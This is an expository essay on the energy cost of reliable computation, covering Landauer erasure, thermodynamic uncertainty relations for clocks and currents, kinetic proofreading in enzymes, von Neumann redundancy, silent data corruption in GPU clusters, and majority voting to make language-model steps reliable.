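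Wimsatt, Boyd and colleagues (2020), in *Refining Landauer's Stack*, tested the minimum on 735 simulated time-symmetric ways of erasing a bit stored by a particle in a double well, with 100,000 runs of each. None used less energy than the minimum, and many came close to it. DaemonicSigil's simulations are consistent with this theory, although they were not designed to test it. Landauer's original method, which is time-symmetric, used about 20 kT at one error in 10¹⁵, where the formula gives a minimum of 17 kT. DaemonicSigil's lower-energy method used 0.81 kT at the same error rate, but took about 1,200 times as long as the typical interval between jumps.

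The five steps for slow erasure are an example of asymmetric driving. The operator lowers the barrier before raising the 1 well, and restores the barrier before lowering the well. In reverse, the well would rise before the barrier fell, so the sequence is not symmetric in time and the logarithmic minimum does not apply. The operator needs to supply only the Landauer bound and the extra energy required for speed. Engineers could not produce this order with a single square-wave clock. They would need at least two control signals, one lagging behind the other, and Wimsatt and colleagues note that this saves energy only if creating the asymmetry takes none.

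The only operations that avoid the energy penalty under time-symmetric driving are those that restore the original state when performed twice, such as a NOT gate or a swap of two bits. A counter that steps from 0 to 1 to 2 and back to 0 is logically reversible, but two steps do not return it to its starting state, so each step would use at least 39 kT at an error rate of one in 10¹⁷. A NAND gate, from which engineers can build any other logic circuit, uses roughly as much energy as erasing its output bit would.

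Riechers and colleagues treat present processors as time-symmetric because a square-wave clock controls them. They estimate from a published rate of chip errors that a logic circuit fails at most once in 10²⁶ operations, which implies that nearly every operation dissipates at least 30 kT. Wimsatt and colleagues give 66 kT for memory chips that fail once in 10²² writes, but their formula gives only 25 kT for a random bit. Even 66 kT is less than a five-hundredth of the 48,000 kT in the roadmap's final CMOS signal. Asymmetric clocks would therefore save very little energy in present chips unless the circuits also recovered their signal energy.

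### Simulated gates near thermal energy

The double well is much simpler than a transistor. In *Stochastic thermodynamic bounds on logical circuit operation*, Helms, Chen and Limmer (2024) simulated CMOS gates running on a few times the thermal voltage. The thermal voltage is kT divided by the charge of an electron, or about 26 millivolts at room temperature. Present chips use about 500 millivolts. In the simulation, electrons hop one at a time between the transistors, the supply, the ground and the gate's output. The hopping rates are consistent with the second law, so the researchers could calculate how much heat each operation releases.

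A single NOT gate responds orders of magnitude faster at low voltage because fewer electrons have to gather at its output, but the output also fluctuates much more, which makes the answer less certain. Charging the output takes longer than draining it because each electron that arrives makes it harder for the next to follow, and many electrons circulate through the transistors without doing anything useful.

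Predictable timing also requires heat. Under a thermodynamic uncertainty relation, which limits how steady a noisy process can be, a gate must release at least 2 kT times the square of its average switching time, divided by the variance of that time. A gate whose switching time has a standard deviation of 10% of the average would have to release at least 200 kT. The simulated gates released more than their minimum at every voltage, but came closer to it when Helms and colleagues accepted a wider range of voltages as a valid 0 or 1. They conclude that the gate's design may be keeping the heat above the minimum, and that a different circuit could in theory do the same job with less heat.

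They also built a memory cell from two NOT gates, each feeding its output to the other. The cell has two distinct states only above about 2.5 thermal voltages. Between 2 and 5 thermal voltages, the average time before it flips by accident rises about 200,000-fold, from about 100 nanoseconds to 20 milliseconds. With the capacitance they chose, the energy lost in charging and draining one output rises about sixfold over the same range, from 40 kT to 250 kT.

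That is still far too unreliable for a computer, because a chip with a billion such cells would have 50 billion accidental flips a second. But each additional thermal voltage multiplies the retention time by about 60. If that trend continued, a billion cells would together flip about once in ten years at around 16 thermal voltages, or 0.4 volts, not far below what chips use now. This is a rough extrapolation, well beyond the range that Helms and colleagues simulated.

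## What thermodynamic uncertainty relations say about precision

Helms and colleagues applied one of a family of thermodynamic uncertainty relations to the timing of their gates. If these relations covered every way of representing a number, precise arithmetic would need far more energy than rough arithmetic.

Barato and Seifert (2015), in *Thermodynamic Uncertainty Relation for Biomolecular Processes*, proposed the original relation. It concerns a current, which here means any net count of events that can run forwards or backwards, such as the steps of a molecular motor along a fibre or the electrons crossing a wire. If X is the count after some time and Σ is the total entropy produced in that time, then

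Var(X)/⟨X⟩² ≥ 2k/Σ,

where Var(X) is the variance of the count and ⟨X⟩ is its average. The left side is the square of the relative error, ε. At temperature T, producing entropy Σ means dissipating an energy of TΣ, so a current with relative error ε must dissipate at least 2kT/ε². The duration does not appear in this minimum, so a slower process cannot get below it.

### The relation for a random walk

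The simplest case is a motor that steps forwards at random at a rate a, and backwards at a lower rate b.

1. After a time t, the average net number of steps is (a − b)t.
2. Forward and backward steps occur independently, so their fluctuations add up, and the variance is (a + b)t. The squared relative error is therefore ε² = (a + b)/[(a − b)²t].
3. Each forward step releases an energy A as heat, and each backward step takes the same amount back from the surroundings. The second law then fixes the ratio of the rates: a/b = e^(A/kT).
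4. The total dissipation is A(a − b)t.
5. Multiplying the dissipation by ε² gives A(a + b)/(a − b), which equals A coth(A/2kT). This is never less than 2kT, and it approaches 2kT as A shrinks towards zero.

When A is large, the motor almost never steps backward, but its forward steps still come at random times, so the relative error after n steps is about 1/√n however hard the motor is driven. Beyond a few kT per step, extra energy is mostly wasted. When A is very small, the motor wastes little energy but makes hardly any net progress.

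A precision of 1% requires at least 20,000 kT, or about 520 eV. Halving the error to 0.5% quadruples this minimum to 80,000 kT, and an error of 0.1% raises it to 2 million kT. Cells power many of their motors with ATP, which releases about 20 kT per molecule, so 1% precision takes at least 1,000 molecules. A motor can approach that minimum only by dividing the energy of each molecule among many small steps. If it used all 20 kT in a single step, it would need about 10,000 molecules, according to the formula in step 5.

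*Cost and Precision of Brownian Clocks* (Barato and Seifert, 2016) applies the relation to molecular clocks that measure an hour to within 1%. A clock whose hand goes round once a minute needs at least 167 positions on its dial, while one whose hand goes round once a second needs only 3. To measure the hour, both clocks must take at least 10,000 steps and dissipate at least 20,000 kT.

### What the general proof assumes

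Barato and Seifert proved the relation for any system close to equilibrium, and for systems with a single cycle of states at any distance from it. For more complicated networks they had only numerical evidence. Gingrich, Horowitz and colleagues (2015), in *Dissipation bounds all steady-state current fluctuations*, supplied a general proof, which makes four main assumptions:

- The system jumps between distinct states, and the chance of each jump depends only on the present state.
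- Every jump can also happen in reverse, and the heat released fixes the ratio of the two rates.
- The rates stay constant, and the system has settled into a steady state.
- The measured quantity is a net count of jumps.

Over a long time t, the probability of observing an average current j instead of the usual J falls as e^(−I(j)t). Gingrich and colleagues showed that I(j) is at most σ(j − J)²/4kJ², where σ is the rate of entropy production. A bell curve that decays at this maximum rate has a relative variance of 2k/σt, so the current's actual relative variance must be at least that large. The limit still holds if the system has more states or more energy-consuming cycles.

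*Dispersion of the time spent in a state* (2017) describes a three-state clock that an observer can read by how long it spends in its states, instead of by its net number of turns. In one limit, a clock read this way can reach any desired precision with arbitrarily little energy.

### Why digits avoid the quadratic cost

A digital machine represents a number in bits rather than by the size of a current. Noise therefore matters only if it flips a bit, which becomes exponentially rarer as the energy per bit rises.

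*Sustaining Moore's Law Through Inexactness* (2017), drawing on work on real CMOS gates, gives the probability that a switch errs as ½ erfc(V/(2√2 s)), where V is the supply voltage, s is the standard deviation of the noise, and erfc is a function for the tail of a bell curve. When V is six times s, the switch errs about once in 740 operations. Doubling V quadruples the switching energy and reduces the errors to about one in a billion. Quadrupling the energy of a steady current would only halve its error.

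Extra digits also take little energy. Seven bits distinguish 128 values, enough for roughly 1% precision. At 39 kT per bit, which limits errors to one in 10¹⁷, they need about 270 kT. Twenty bits give one part in a million for 780 kT, whereas a current of that precision would dissipate at least 2 × 10¹² kT. Storing a bit for longer adds only a little to the energy needed. *Information entropy and thermal entropy* (2017) treats each burst of noise as a new chance for the bit to flip, so the risk grows in proportion to the storage time. Holding a bit a billion times longer at the same overall risk takes an additional kT ln 10⁹, or about 21 kT, of bit energy.

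Noise in an analog circuit can also build up over the many steps of a calculation. A digital gate outputs a full-strength 0 or 1, which removes small disturbances before they accumulate. According to *The Norton Theorem for Quantum Circuits and Systems* (2026), digital addition with 16 bits takes only twice as much energy as with 8. The same improvement in the precision of a steady current would multiply its minimum dissipation by 65,536.

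A resistor carrying a current exactly reaches the limit set by the thermodynamic uncertainty relation. In a time t at voltage V, a resistance R passes an average charge of Vt/R, with a variance of 2kTt/R from thermal noise. The squared relative error is therefore 2kT divided by the heat the resistor gives off, V²t/R. An analog circuit that represents a number by such a current must give off four times as much heat to halve the relative error.

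A circuit can instead store an analog value as a voltage on a capacitor, without a steady current. Thermal noise still makes the required energy grow as 1/ε², and 1% precision takes about 5,000 kT. But a carefully designed circuit could in principle recover this signal energy, while the energy in the uncertainty relation has already become heat.

The table compares the minimum energy for an analog result carried by a steady current with the energy of a digital multiplication. The digital figures assume that a multiplier has 320 gates at 8 bits, that the gate count grows as the square of the number of bits, and that each gate switches one signal and loses all of that signal's energy.

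| Precision | Steady current, minimum (kT) | Digital, 39 kT per gate (kT) | Digital, CMOS roadmap floor (kT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 510 | 3,100 | 3.8 million |
| 8 bits | 130,000 | 12,000 | 15 million |
| 12 bits | 34 million | 28,000 | 35 million |
| 16 bits | 8.6 billion | 50,000 | 61 million |

Compared with gates that use only 39 kT, the current uses less energy up to about 5 bits of precision. Compared with the best CMOS gates on the industry roadmap, it uses less energy up to about 12 bits, because those gates use far more energy than reliability requires. Real analog circuits also use more than their minimum, so in practice the current loses its advantage at fewer bits. *Exploiting Errors for Efficiency* (2018), a survey of computing with imprecise hardware, finds that analog circuits tend to use more energy than digital ones at higher precision but can be attractive where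 low precision is enough.

The two methods can also be combined. *The Norton Theorem for Quantum Circuits and Systems* describes a 12-bit counter made of three 4-bit analog units. When one unit overflows, it sends a pulse to the next, like carrying a one in addition. Based on the table, three 4-bit currents would need about 1,500 kT in total, compared with 34 million kT for a single 12-bit current.

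### Clocks that beat the relation

The thermodynamic uncertainty relation is harder to avoid in a clock, because a clock's output is the timing of a physical event. Helms and colleagues simulated a common electronic clock, in which three NOT gates form a ring. With an odd number of gates, the ring has no consistent set of 0s and 1s to settle into, so its voltages keep cycling. The clock kept its rhythm best at about 7 thermal voltages, but even then only for about three and a half cycles. Feeding in an external sine wave close to the ring's natural frequency made the cycles steadier without a matching increase in heat. The relation does not cover this arrangement, because the external signal makes the circuit's rates vary with time.

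Barato and Seifert found in 2016 that an external rhythm could in theory make the energy needed for a given precision arbitrarily small. In their design, a barrier moves step by step round a ring of states and sweeps a particle ahead of it. The state next to the barrier has a higher energy, so the particle is rarely there and the barrier seldom has to do work on it. With 64 states and an energy difference of 5.7 kT, 1% precision takes about 1,100 kT instead of 20,000 kT. The calculation leaves out the energy needed to move the barrier on schedule. The review *Stochastic thermodynamics* (2017) notes that including this energy effectively restores the original limit.

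A pendulum can keep a regular rhythm while dissipating much less energy. Pietzonka (2021), in *Classical Pendulum Clocks Break the Thermodynamic Uncertainty Relation*, modelled a microscopic clock with an escapement, the catch that lets a clock's hand advance one step at each swing. The pendulum is in thermal equilibrium with its surroundings, so thermal noise alone keeps it swinging and it produces no entropy. At each swing, the escapement lets the hand step forwards or backwards. A driving force that supplies an energy A per step makes a forward step e^(A/kT) times as likely as a backward one.

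With almost no friction, the swings are perfectly regular and the only errors are backward steps, which become exponentially rarer as A increases. The dissipation multiplied by ε² is then 2A/sinh(A/kT). At A = 5 kT this product is 0.13 kT, compared with the minimum of 2 kT in the original relation, and 1% precision requires dissipating about 1,350 kT. The product can stay below that minimum even when friction is so strong that the pendulum's rhythm lasts for barely one swing.

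The general proof fails here because of inertia. It requires every jump to have a reverse, but a pendulum moving to the right cannot return to its previous position without first reversing its velocity. Under the proof's assumptions, such one-way motion would produce infinite entropy, although the real amount is finite.

Pietzonka assumes that the hand exerts no force on the pendulum and that working the catch takes negligible energy. He also simulated a more realistic clock in which the hand pushes the pendulum, and it also violated the relation. Precision still requires some energy, because a hand that has to keep moving at a definite speed must dissipate at least a minimum amount. *Universal Thermodynamic Law Governing Stochastic Pendulum Clocks* (Izumida, 2026) derives a separate relation between precision and entropy production for clocks of this kind.

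Quantum mechanics allows a much larger improvement, at least in theory. In *Precision is not limited by the second law of thermodynamics*, Meier, Minoguchi and colleagues (2024) designed a clock in which a single packet of energy travels as a wave round a ring of n sites. The clock ticks when the packet jumps from the last site back to the first. A temperature difference drives this jump, which is the only step that produces entropy, so a longer ring improves the timing without adding dissipation as the packet travels.

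The average travel time grows in proportion to n, but the spread in travel times grows only as n^(1/3). The number of ticks before the clock is off by one tick therefore grows as n^(4/3). Longer rings need rarer backward jumps, and Meier and colleagues found that an entropy production of 4k ln n per tick makes them rare enough. Together, these results mean that the number of accurate ticks grows as e^(Σ/3k), where Σ is now the entropy produced per tick. The original relation would allow at most Σ/2k ticks. Ignoring constant factors, a clock accurate for 10,000 ticks would need about 1,000 sites and 28k of entropy per tick, whereas the original relation would require at least 20,000k per tick.

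This result assumes that the packet never loses energy on its way round the ring. Any loss sets a maximum length, beyond which the exponential improvement stops. The evidence is entirely theoretical, with simulations of up to 1,000 sites when the jump never runs backwards and up to 200 when it can. Engineers have built chains of about 100 superconducting resonators that might serve as the ring. Reading the clock could use up much of the saving. According to *Roadmap on Quantum Thermodynamics* (2025), reading out the ticks was the largest source of dissipation in keeping time at that scale in an experiment with a semiconductor quantum dot. Other quantum designs gain less. *A Quantum Mechanical Pendulum Clock* (2025) describes one that beats the classical limit, but its accuracy stops improving beyond a certain dissipation because its escapement has too few quantum states.

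### Sending signals and running computations

Communication has a similar limit that also involves speed. Lahiri, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli (2016), in *A universal tradeoff between power, precision and speed in physical communication*, considered a device whose state follows a changing signal, while a receiver estimates the signal from a single look at the device. They proved that

precision × speed² ≤ P/(kTτ).

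Precision is one divided by the variance of the estimate, speed is the signal's rate of change, and P is the extra power dissipated because the signal changes. The time τ is the device's shortest response time that the signal affects.

A bead on a spring in a thick fluid exactly reaches this limit when someone slowly moves the other end of the spring and a receiver reads the bead's position. Moving twice as fast doubles the drag, so it takes four times the power. A stiffer spring makes the bead follow more closely and respond sooner without using more power. The proof assumes that the signal changes slowly compared with the device's response time. If the signal crosses its full range in 100 response times, following it to within 1% dissipates at least 100 kT per crossing. This minimum is far below 20,000 kT, but it still quadruples when the error halves. A digital link avoids most of the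 increase by sending more bits, each of which the receiver only has to read as 0 or 1.

The original relation does not apply to a computation that starts, runs and stops under changing controls. Ray, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Thermodynamic uncertainty theorem*, studied such operations under time-symmetric driving. They considered quantities that change sign when the process runs in reverse, such as heat and work. For these, the smallest possible relative variance is

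1/⟨tanh(Σ/2k)⟩ − 1,

where Σ varies from run to run and the brackets denote an average. The precision thus depends on how the entropy production is distributed as well as on its average. A simpler but looser limit uses only the average and requires the relative variance to be at least 2/(e^(Σ/k) − 1). At 1% precision, this requires only about 10 kT, and halving the error adds just 1.4 kT.

Ray and colleagues simulated 1,366 ways of resetting a bit and 1,193 ways of swapping its two values. In many of them, the steadiest measurable quantity fluctuated less than the original relation allows, and some swaps came close to the best precision possible for their average entropy production. In others it fluctuated more, usually because the entropy production varied widely. These relations limit the scatter in quantities such as heat, so they do not set the chance that a reset or swap gives the wrong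 bit.

### Whether this limits a digital AI system

None of these relations significantly limits arithmetic in current AI chips. These chips store numbers as digits, so extra precision requires more bits and gates, and the energy required grows far more slowly than 1/ε².

The clock is not a serious limit either. Suppose a 3 GHz clock obeyed the original relation and the length of its cycles varied by 1%. It would have to dissipate 20,000 kT per cycle, or about a quarter of a microwatt. Reducing the variation to 0.01% would raise this to 2.5 milliwatts, a tiny fraction of the hundreds of watts that an AI chip uses. The original relation does not apply to the clocks in most computers, because they take their timing from a vibrating quartz crystal, which has inertia and very little friction. Distributing the clock signal across the chip takes far more energy, but that energy charges wires and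 transistors.

Timing could matter for digital chips that run on a few thermal voltages, where the minimum energy for a gate with reasonably regular timing is no longer small compared with the energy of its signal. Helms and colleagues point out that a circuit with unpredictable gates needs a longer wait to ensure that each operation has finished. A designer could therefore accept less regular gates and run the chip more slowly, but the chip would also produce more heat during the longer wait.

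The minimum energy rises with the square of the precision, which affects analog AI chips most directly. Neural networks often work with 8 bits or fewer, and at 8 bits the minimum for a steady current is about 0.5 fJ, less than a hundredth of the 64 fJ estimated for a digital multiplication at the CMOS roadmap's floor. The relation therefore allows efficient low-precision analog hardware. At 16 bits the minimum is about 36,000 fJ, more than a hundred times the energy of the digital multiplication, so an analog machine that needed 16 bits would have to split its numbers into digits.

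## Proofreading, redundancy and the price of reliable reasoning

Digits can make each number precise, but a long calculation also needs every step to be right, and small error rates add up over many steps. *Many will enter, few will win* gives an example from biology. For even half of its 300-amino-acid proteins to be flawless, a cell must get fewer than about 0.2% of the steps wrong. If it relied only on how well each molecule fits, its error rate would be above 5%. At 5%, only about one protein in five million would be flawless. Cells reach the lower error rate by using energy to check their work, and engineers use related methods to make computers and AI systems more reliable.

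### How an enzyme checks twice

An enzyme that has to pick one molecule out of several similar ones relies on the right one binding more tightly. If the difference in binding energy is ΔE, the wrong molecule falls off e^(ΔE/kT) times as readily. The ratio of wrong to right products can then be no lower than

f = e^(−ΔE/kT).

A difference of 4.6 kT gives f = 0.01, or one error in 100. *Thermodynamic constraints* (1980) states this as a limit on every reaction pathway without error correction, however many intermediate steps it has.

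John Hopfield explained how cells get below this limit with a three-step scheme in *Kinetic Proofreading* (1974), and Jacques Ninio independently published an equivalent scheme in 1975.

1. A molecule binds to the enzyme. Most of the wrong ones fall off, which leaves one wrong molecule for every 100 right ones.
2. The enzyme breaks down a fuel molecule such as ATP. This pushes the bound molecule into a high-energy state, from which it almost never goes back.
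3. The enzyme either completes the product or releases the molecule through a separate exit. A wrong molecule is again 100 times as likely to fall off in any given moment.

Two tests that each have a ratio f of 0.01 can approach a combined ratio of f², or 0.0001. The fuel is necessary because it makes the exit one-way. Without it, molecules would also enter through the exit, and wrong ones could reach the last step without passing the first test.

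The second test also rejects some right molecules. Suppose a right molecule leaves at r times the rate at which the enzyme completes it, so a wrong one leaves at 100r times the completion rate. A right product then takes 1 + r attempts on average and a wrong one takes 1 + 100r, and each attempt uses one fuel molecule. The second test multiplies the error ratio by (1 + r)/(1 + 100r).

| r | Fuel molecules per right product | Errors |
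|---|---|---|
| 0 (no second test) | 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 10 | 11 | 1 in 9,100 |
| 100 | 101 | 1 in 9,900 |

The first tenfold reduction in errors takes only 10% more fuel. Going from one error in 9,100 to one in 9,900 takes nine times as much, and no finite amount of fuel can lower the error rate to one in 10,000.

*Direct experimental evidence for kinetic proofreading in amino acylation of tRNAIle* (Hopfield, Yamane and colleagues, 1976) tested the idea by measuring how much ATP, the cell's fuel, an enzyme used. The enzyme attaches the amino acid isoleucine to the molecule that delivers it to the ribosome, but it sometimes picks up valine, a very similar amino acid. Without proofreading, making each product should take one ATP molecule, whichever amino acid it contains. The group measured 1.5 ATP per product with isoleucine and 270 with valine,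 so the second test, proofreading, cut errors by a factor of 180. Earlier work had shown that the first test cuts them by a factor of about 100. Together, the two tests allow about one error in 18,000.

The 270 ATP adds very little to the enzyme's total fuel use, because wrong molecules seldom get past the first test. When valine and isoleucine are equally abundant, valine accounts for about 0.015 ATP of the extra fuel used per correct product. The other 0.5 ATP goes on isoleucine that the enzyme picked correctly and then discarded.

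### Speed, energy and error in longer chains of checks

An enzyme can have more than one driven test. The strictness of each test then greatly affects fuel use, because a molecule that fails any test has to start again. Five strict tests with r = 10 and ten lenient tests with r = 0.1 both reduce errors by a factor of roughly 10¹⁰, but the strict tests use about 177,000 fuel molecules per correct product, while the lenient ones use about 18.

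Murugan, Huse and Leibler (2012), in *Speed, dissipation, and error in kinetic proofreading*, found that large proofreading networks can work exponentially faster at a somewhat higher error rate. They compared an enzyme's progress through such a network with the growth of microtubules, fibres inside cells that grow and then suddenly shrink. An enzyme that resets too often hardly ever finishes, just as a fibre that shrinks too often never gets long. The fast regime lies close to the point where growth begins to outpace shrinkage, and they think several real enzymes may operate there.

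In *Pareto optimal fronts of kinetic proofreading*, Chiuchiu, Mondal and Pigolotti (2022) searched by computer for the best combinations of speed, error and dissipation. More tests improved the trade-off, as in the example above, but the enzyme slowed sharply near the minimum error. By their formulas, a five-stage enzyme that halves the gap between its error and the minimum becomes 32 times slower and dissipates 16 times as much energy per product. The energy of roughly one ATP was enough fuel, and quadrupling it changed little.

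Real enzymes differ in how much energy they use beyond what accuracy requires. According to *The energy cost and optimal design of networks for biological discrimination* (2021), the enzyme that copies the DNA of the virus T7 works very close to the minimum dissipation for its error rate. The ribosome of the bacterium *E. coli* dissipates far more than its minimum, possibly to make proteins faster. *Nonequilibrium Theory for Molecular Machine Design* argues that speed, accuracy and energy conflict only when a system is at the limit of what its reaction rates allow. A poorly tuned machine can improve one of them without worsening the others.

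### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Von Neumann studied the same problem for computers in lectures he gave in 1952, when their parts failed often. His simplest remedy was to run three copies of a calculation and feed their outputs into a gate that follows the majority. If each copy is wrong with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. The majority gate is also unreliable, and gives the opposite of its proper output with probability ε. The error after the vote is therefore

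p′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³).

When ε is 1%, repeated rounds of voting hold the error at about 1.03%, however long the calculation runs. When ε is 10%, the error settles at about 15%. Voting no longer works when ε is above 1/6. This is because, when p is close to one half, each round multiplies its distance from one half by 1.5(1 − 2ε), which is greater than 1 only if ε is below 1/6. Noisier gates add errors faster than voting removes them, and the output drifts towards a coin flip. This noise threshold depends on the type of gate, but every type has a level of noise beyond which redundancy cannot keep a long calculation reliable.

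Voting in this way never brings the error below ε, because the last gate can always fail. Von Neumann therefore proposed carrying each signal on a bundle of wires throughout the machine, and counting the bundle as a 1 if nearly all of its wires carry a 1. He calculated that, with gates that fail once in 200 operations, a bundle of 10,000 wires would fail with a probability of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per operation, and a bundle of 20,000 wires with a probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹.

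Making a bundle ten times more reliable takes about 1,200 more wires. The bundle fails only when a large share of its wires go wrong together, and each additional wire makes that less likely by a constant factor, so the number of wires grows only with the logarithm of the reliability. A calculation with a million times as many steps needs a failure rate a million times lower, which takes about 7,000 extra wires per bundle.

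Redundancy is a very inefficient way to reduce errors from thermal noise. A switch that errs once in 200 operations needs a bit energy of about 5.3 kT, so a redundant circuit of 10,000 such switches needs 53,000 kT. A single switch with a bit energy of 23 kT fails just as rarely. Extra copies and extra energy per switch both reduce errors exponentially, but adding copies uses far more energy in total, so ordinary logic circuits don't vote on every operation. Redundancy is useful against faults that extra energy cannot fix, such as a worn-out transistor.

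### How often AI hardware gets a calculation wrong

Silent data corruption occurs when hardware returns a wrong result without warning. These faults are rare on any one chip, but training a large model can occupy more than 10,000 GPUs for months. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) cites a report by Meta that attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of training to silent corruption. With 16,000 GPUs, that is one interruption per 3.5 million GPU-hours.

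Counting interruptions misses the faults that nobody notices. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that looked for such faults during 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance. It found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, and only three of the incidents caused a visible failure. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a single GPU would run for about 220 years between incidents, but a cluster of 10,000 would have one every eight days.

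The faults behave differently from thermal noise. Lei and colleagues traced every incident to a GPU with a lasting defect. On one of these GPUs, they multiplied the same two tables of numbers 920,000 times and saw only three kinds of wrong result. Where the correct value was about −8.6 × 10²⁰, the GPU occasionally returned a value near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. The errors appeared only when the inputs fell within certain ranges.

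Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters and found that many had become faulty with age. Testing before deployment caught only a quarter of the cases, while 40% appeared after about a year of use. The manufacturer's analysis pointed to electrical resistance that drifts under heavy use. Standard tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs, because a fault may appear only when a particular program runs on particular data. In one case, engineers restarted training ten times from the same saved model, and six of the runs went visibly wrong, at different points.

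Silent corruption is therefore an engineering limit, and checking for it takes little energy. AEGIS checks matrix multiplications using row sums. The sum of each row of the product should equal the result of multiplying the first matrix by the row sums of the second, which takes far less arithmetic than the full product. If the two differ, AEGIS repeats the calculation when the GPU would otherwise be idle. The system slowed training by 0.86%, whereas running everything three times would have tripled the energy use. Lei and colleagues know of one faulty GPU that AEGIS missed.

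Repairing an error can also take little computation once a check has found it. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) deliberately corrupted the training of models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. The faults caused sudden jumps in the loss and, in some cases, lasting changes to the weights. Repeating the most recent training step after detecting a harmful update limited the damage.

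### Errors that come from the model

Language models make mistakes far more often than the hardware does. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested language models on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves. Leading models of 2025 usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, which takes 31 to 63 moves, but with more disks their success rate fell to zero. When asked for a single move at a time, the small model gpt-4.1-mini got about one in 1,000 wrong.

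A rough calculation suggests that hardware incidents are far rarer than a model's own mistakes. If ByteDance's GPUs each ran at the 390 trillion operations per second that Meta reported for Llama 4, they performed about 3 × 10²⁴ operations per incident. A model with 100 billion weights uses around 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, or 10¹⁴ for a 500-token answer. One hardware incident would then occur for about every 30 billion answers. A model that makes one mistake in 1,000 answers errs about 30 million times as often. The comparison is loose, because one incident can corrupt many results and some incidents escape detection, but the gap is so large that hardware faults are very unlikely to be what limits a model's reasoning.

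The errors that matter in present AI systems come from arithmetic that is executed correctly but leads to a wrong answer, so reducing thermal noise further would not make these systems more reliable.

### Paying for accuracy with repeated answers

Developers can correct these errors by asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. Suppose each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, and all wrong answers are the same. Three votes fail when at least two are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. Five votes reduce this to about 0.9%. Each further pair of votes cuts the error rate by about a factor of three, so reducing it to one in a billion takes 35 votes.

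The assumption that errors are independent is the weak point. Suppose instead that the model has learned something false and so always gives the same wrong answer to 2% of the questions. Its errors on the rest are independent and bring its overall error rate to 10%.

| Votes | Error if all mistakes are independent | Error if 2% of questions always go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
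| 5 | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 2.0% |

More votes cannot bring the errors in the second column below 2%. Voting also increases the error on questions that the model usually gets wrong. If it repeats the same wrong answer 60% of the time, three votes raise the error to 65% and five raise it to 68%. An error rate of one half is the threshold here, similar to von Neumann's noise threshold, but it applies to each question separately, so a model with an excellent average can still exceed it on a few questions.

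Stopping early saves votes when the answers agree. Meyerson and colleagues used a rule that accepts the first answer to get k votes ahead of every other. If there is only one competing wrong answer and the model is right with probability p, the rule picks the wrong one with probability

1/(1 + (p/(1 − p))^k).

When each vote has a 10% chance of being wrong, stopping once one answer leads by three votes gives the wrong answer 0.14% of the time and takes 3.7 votes on average. Taking the majority of a fixed seven votes gives the wrong answer 0.27% of the time, so stopping at a lead of three is more accurate and uses about half as many votes.

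### A million steps without a mistake

Meyerson and colleagues applied this rule to the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. With one error per 1,000 moves and no voting, the chance of finishing without a mistake is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶. Their system, MAKER, gave each move to a fresh call to gpt-4.1-mini. The prompt contained a strategy for the puzzle, the disks' current position and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. MAKER accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead.

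MAKER completed all the moves without an error. By the formula, a lead of three reduces the error rate per move from one in 1,000 to one in a billion, which leaves about a 0.1% chance of failure over the whole puzzle. With a lead of two, it would have succeeded only about a third of the time. Each extra vote of lead cuts errors by another factor of 1,000, so a task with a billion steps would need a lead of only four. The required lead grows logarithmically with the number of steps, as in von Neumann's bundles. MAKER used slightly more than three calls per move, and since the calls can run in parallel, they mostly add energy use and expense rather than time.

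Voting worked only because the task was divided into very small pieces. A model that gets a single move right 99% of the time would get all 500 moves in a sequence right less than 1% of the time. Different attempts would then almost never match, so voting could not produce agreement. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost grows exponentially with the number of steps in each piece.

Errors were correlated even in this simple puzzle. If mistakes had been independent and equally likely on every move, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million moves. The actual number was much higher when the system accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. MAKER therefore discarded any answer that exceeded 750 tokens or broke the required format and asked again, though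 one move still took 18 rounds.

The experiment is strong evidence that voting can make a model carry out a known procedure reliably. It is much weaker evidence about reasoning in general, because the prompt supplied the strategy and the researchers had divided the task into steps. A short conventional program also solves the puzzle perfectly. In most research or planning, nobody knows the right steps in advance, and two good answers may not match word for word.

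### Verification and the limits of the molecular comparison

Where answers are hard to compare, a separate check can replace the vote. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker accepts 81 right ones and one wrong one, so the error rate among accepted answers falls to 1.2%. A second, independent check of the same quality would cut it to 0.14%. The first check also rejects nine of the 90 right answers, the same kind of waste that Hopfield and colleagues found in their enzyme.

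The arithmetic of proofreading therefore applies fairly well to AI. Each independent check reduces the odds of an error by a fixed factor, so long tasks need only a few more checks per step than short ones. In both cases, small steps with a check after each take much less work than one long attempt that must start again after any failure.

The physics of molecular proofreading does not carry over to language models. An enzyme's error ratio f follows from a difference in binding energy, and the second law prevents the enzyme from doing better without fuel. A language model's error rate depends on its training, its prompt and the difficulty of the question. Physicists have derived links between energy and error for simple physical classifiers and for reliable bit erasure, but no theorem extends the molecular bound to a language model's mistakes. Better training can make a model more accurate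 with no extra energy per answer.

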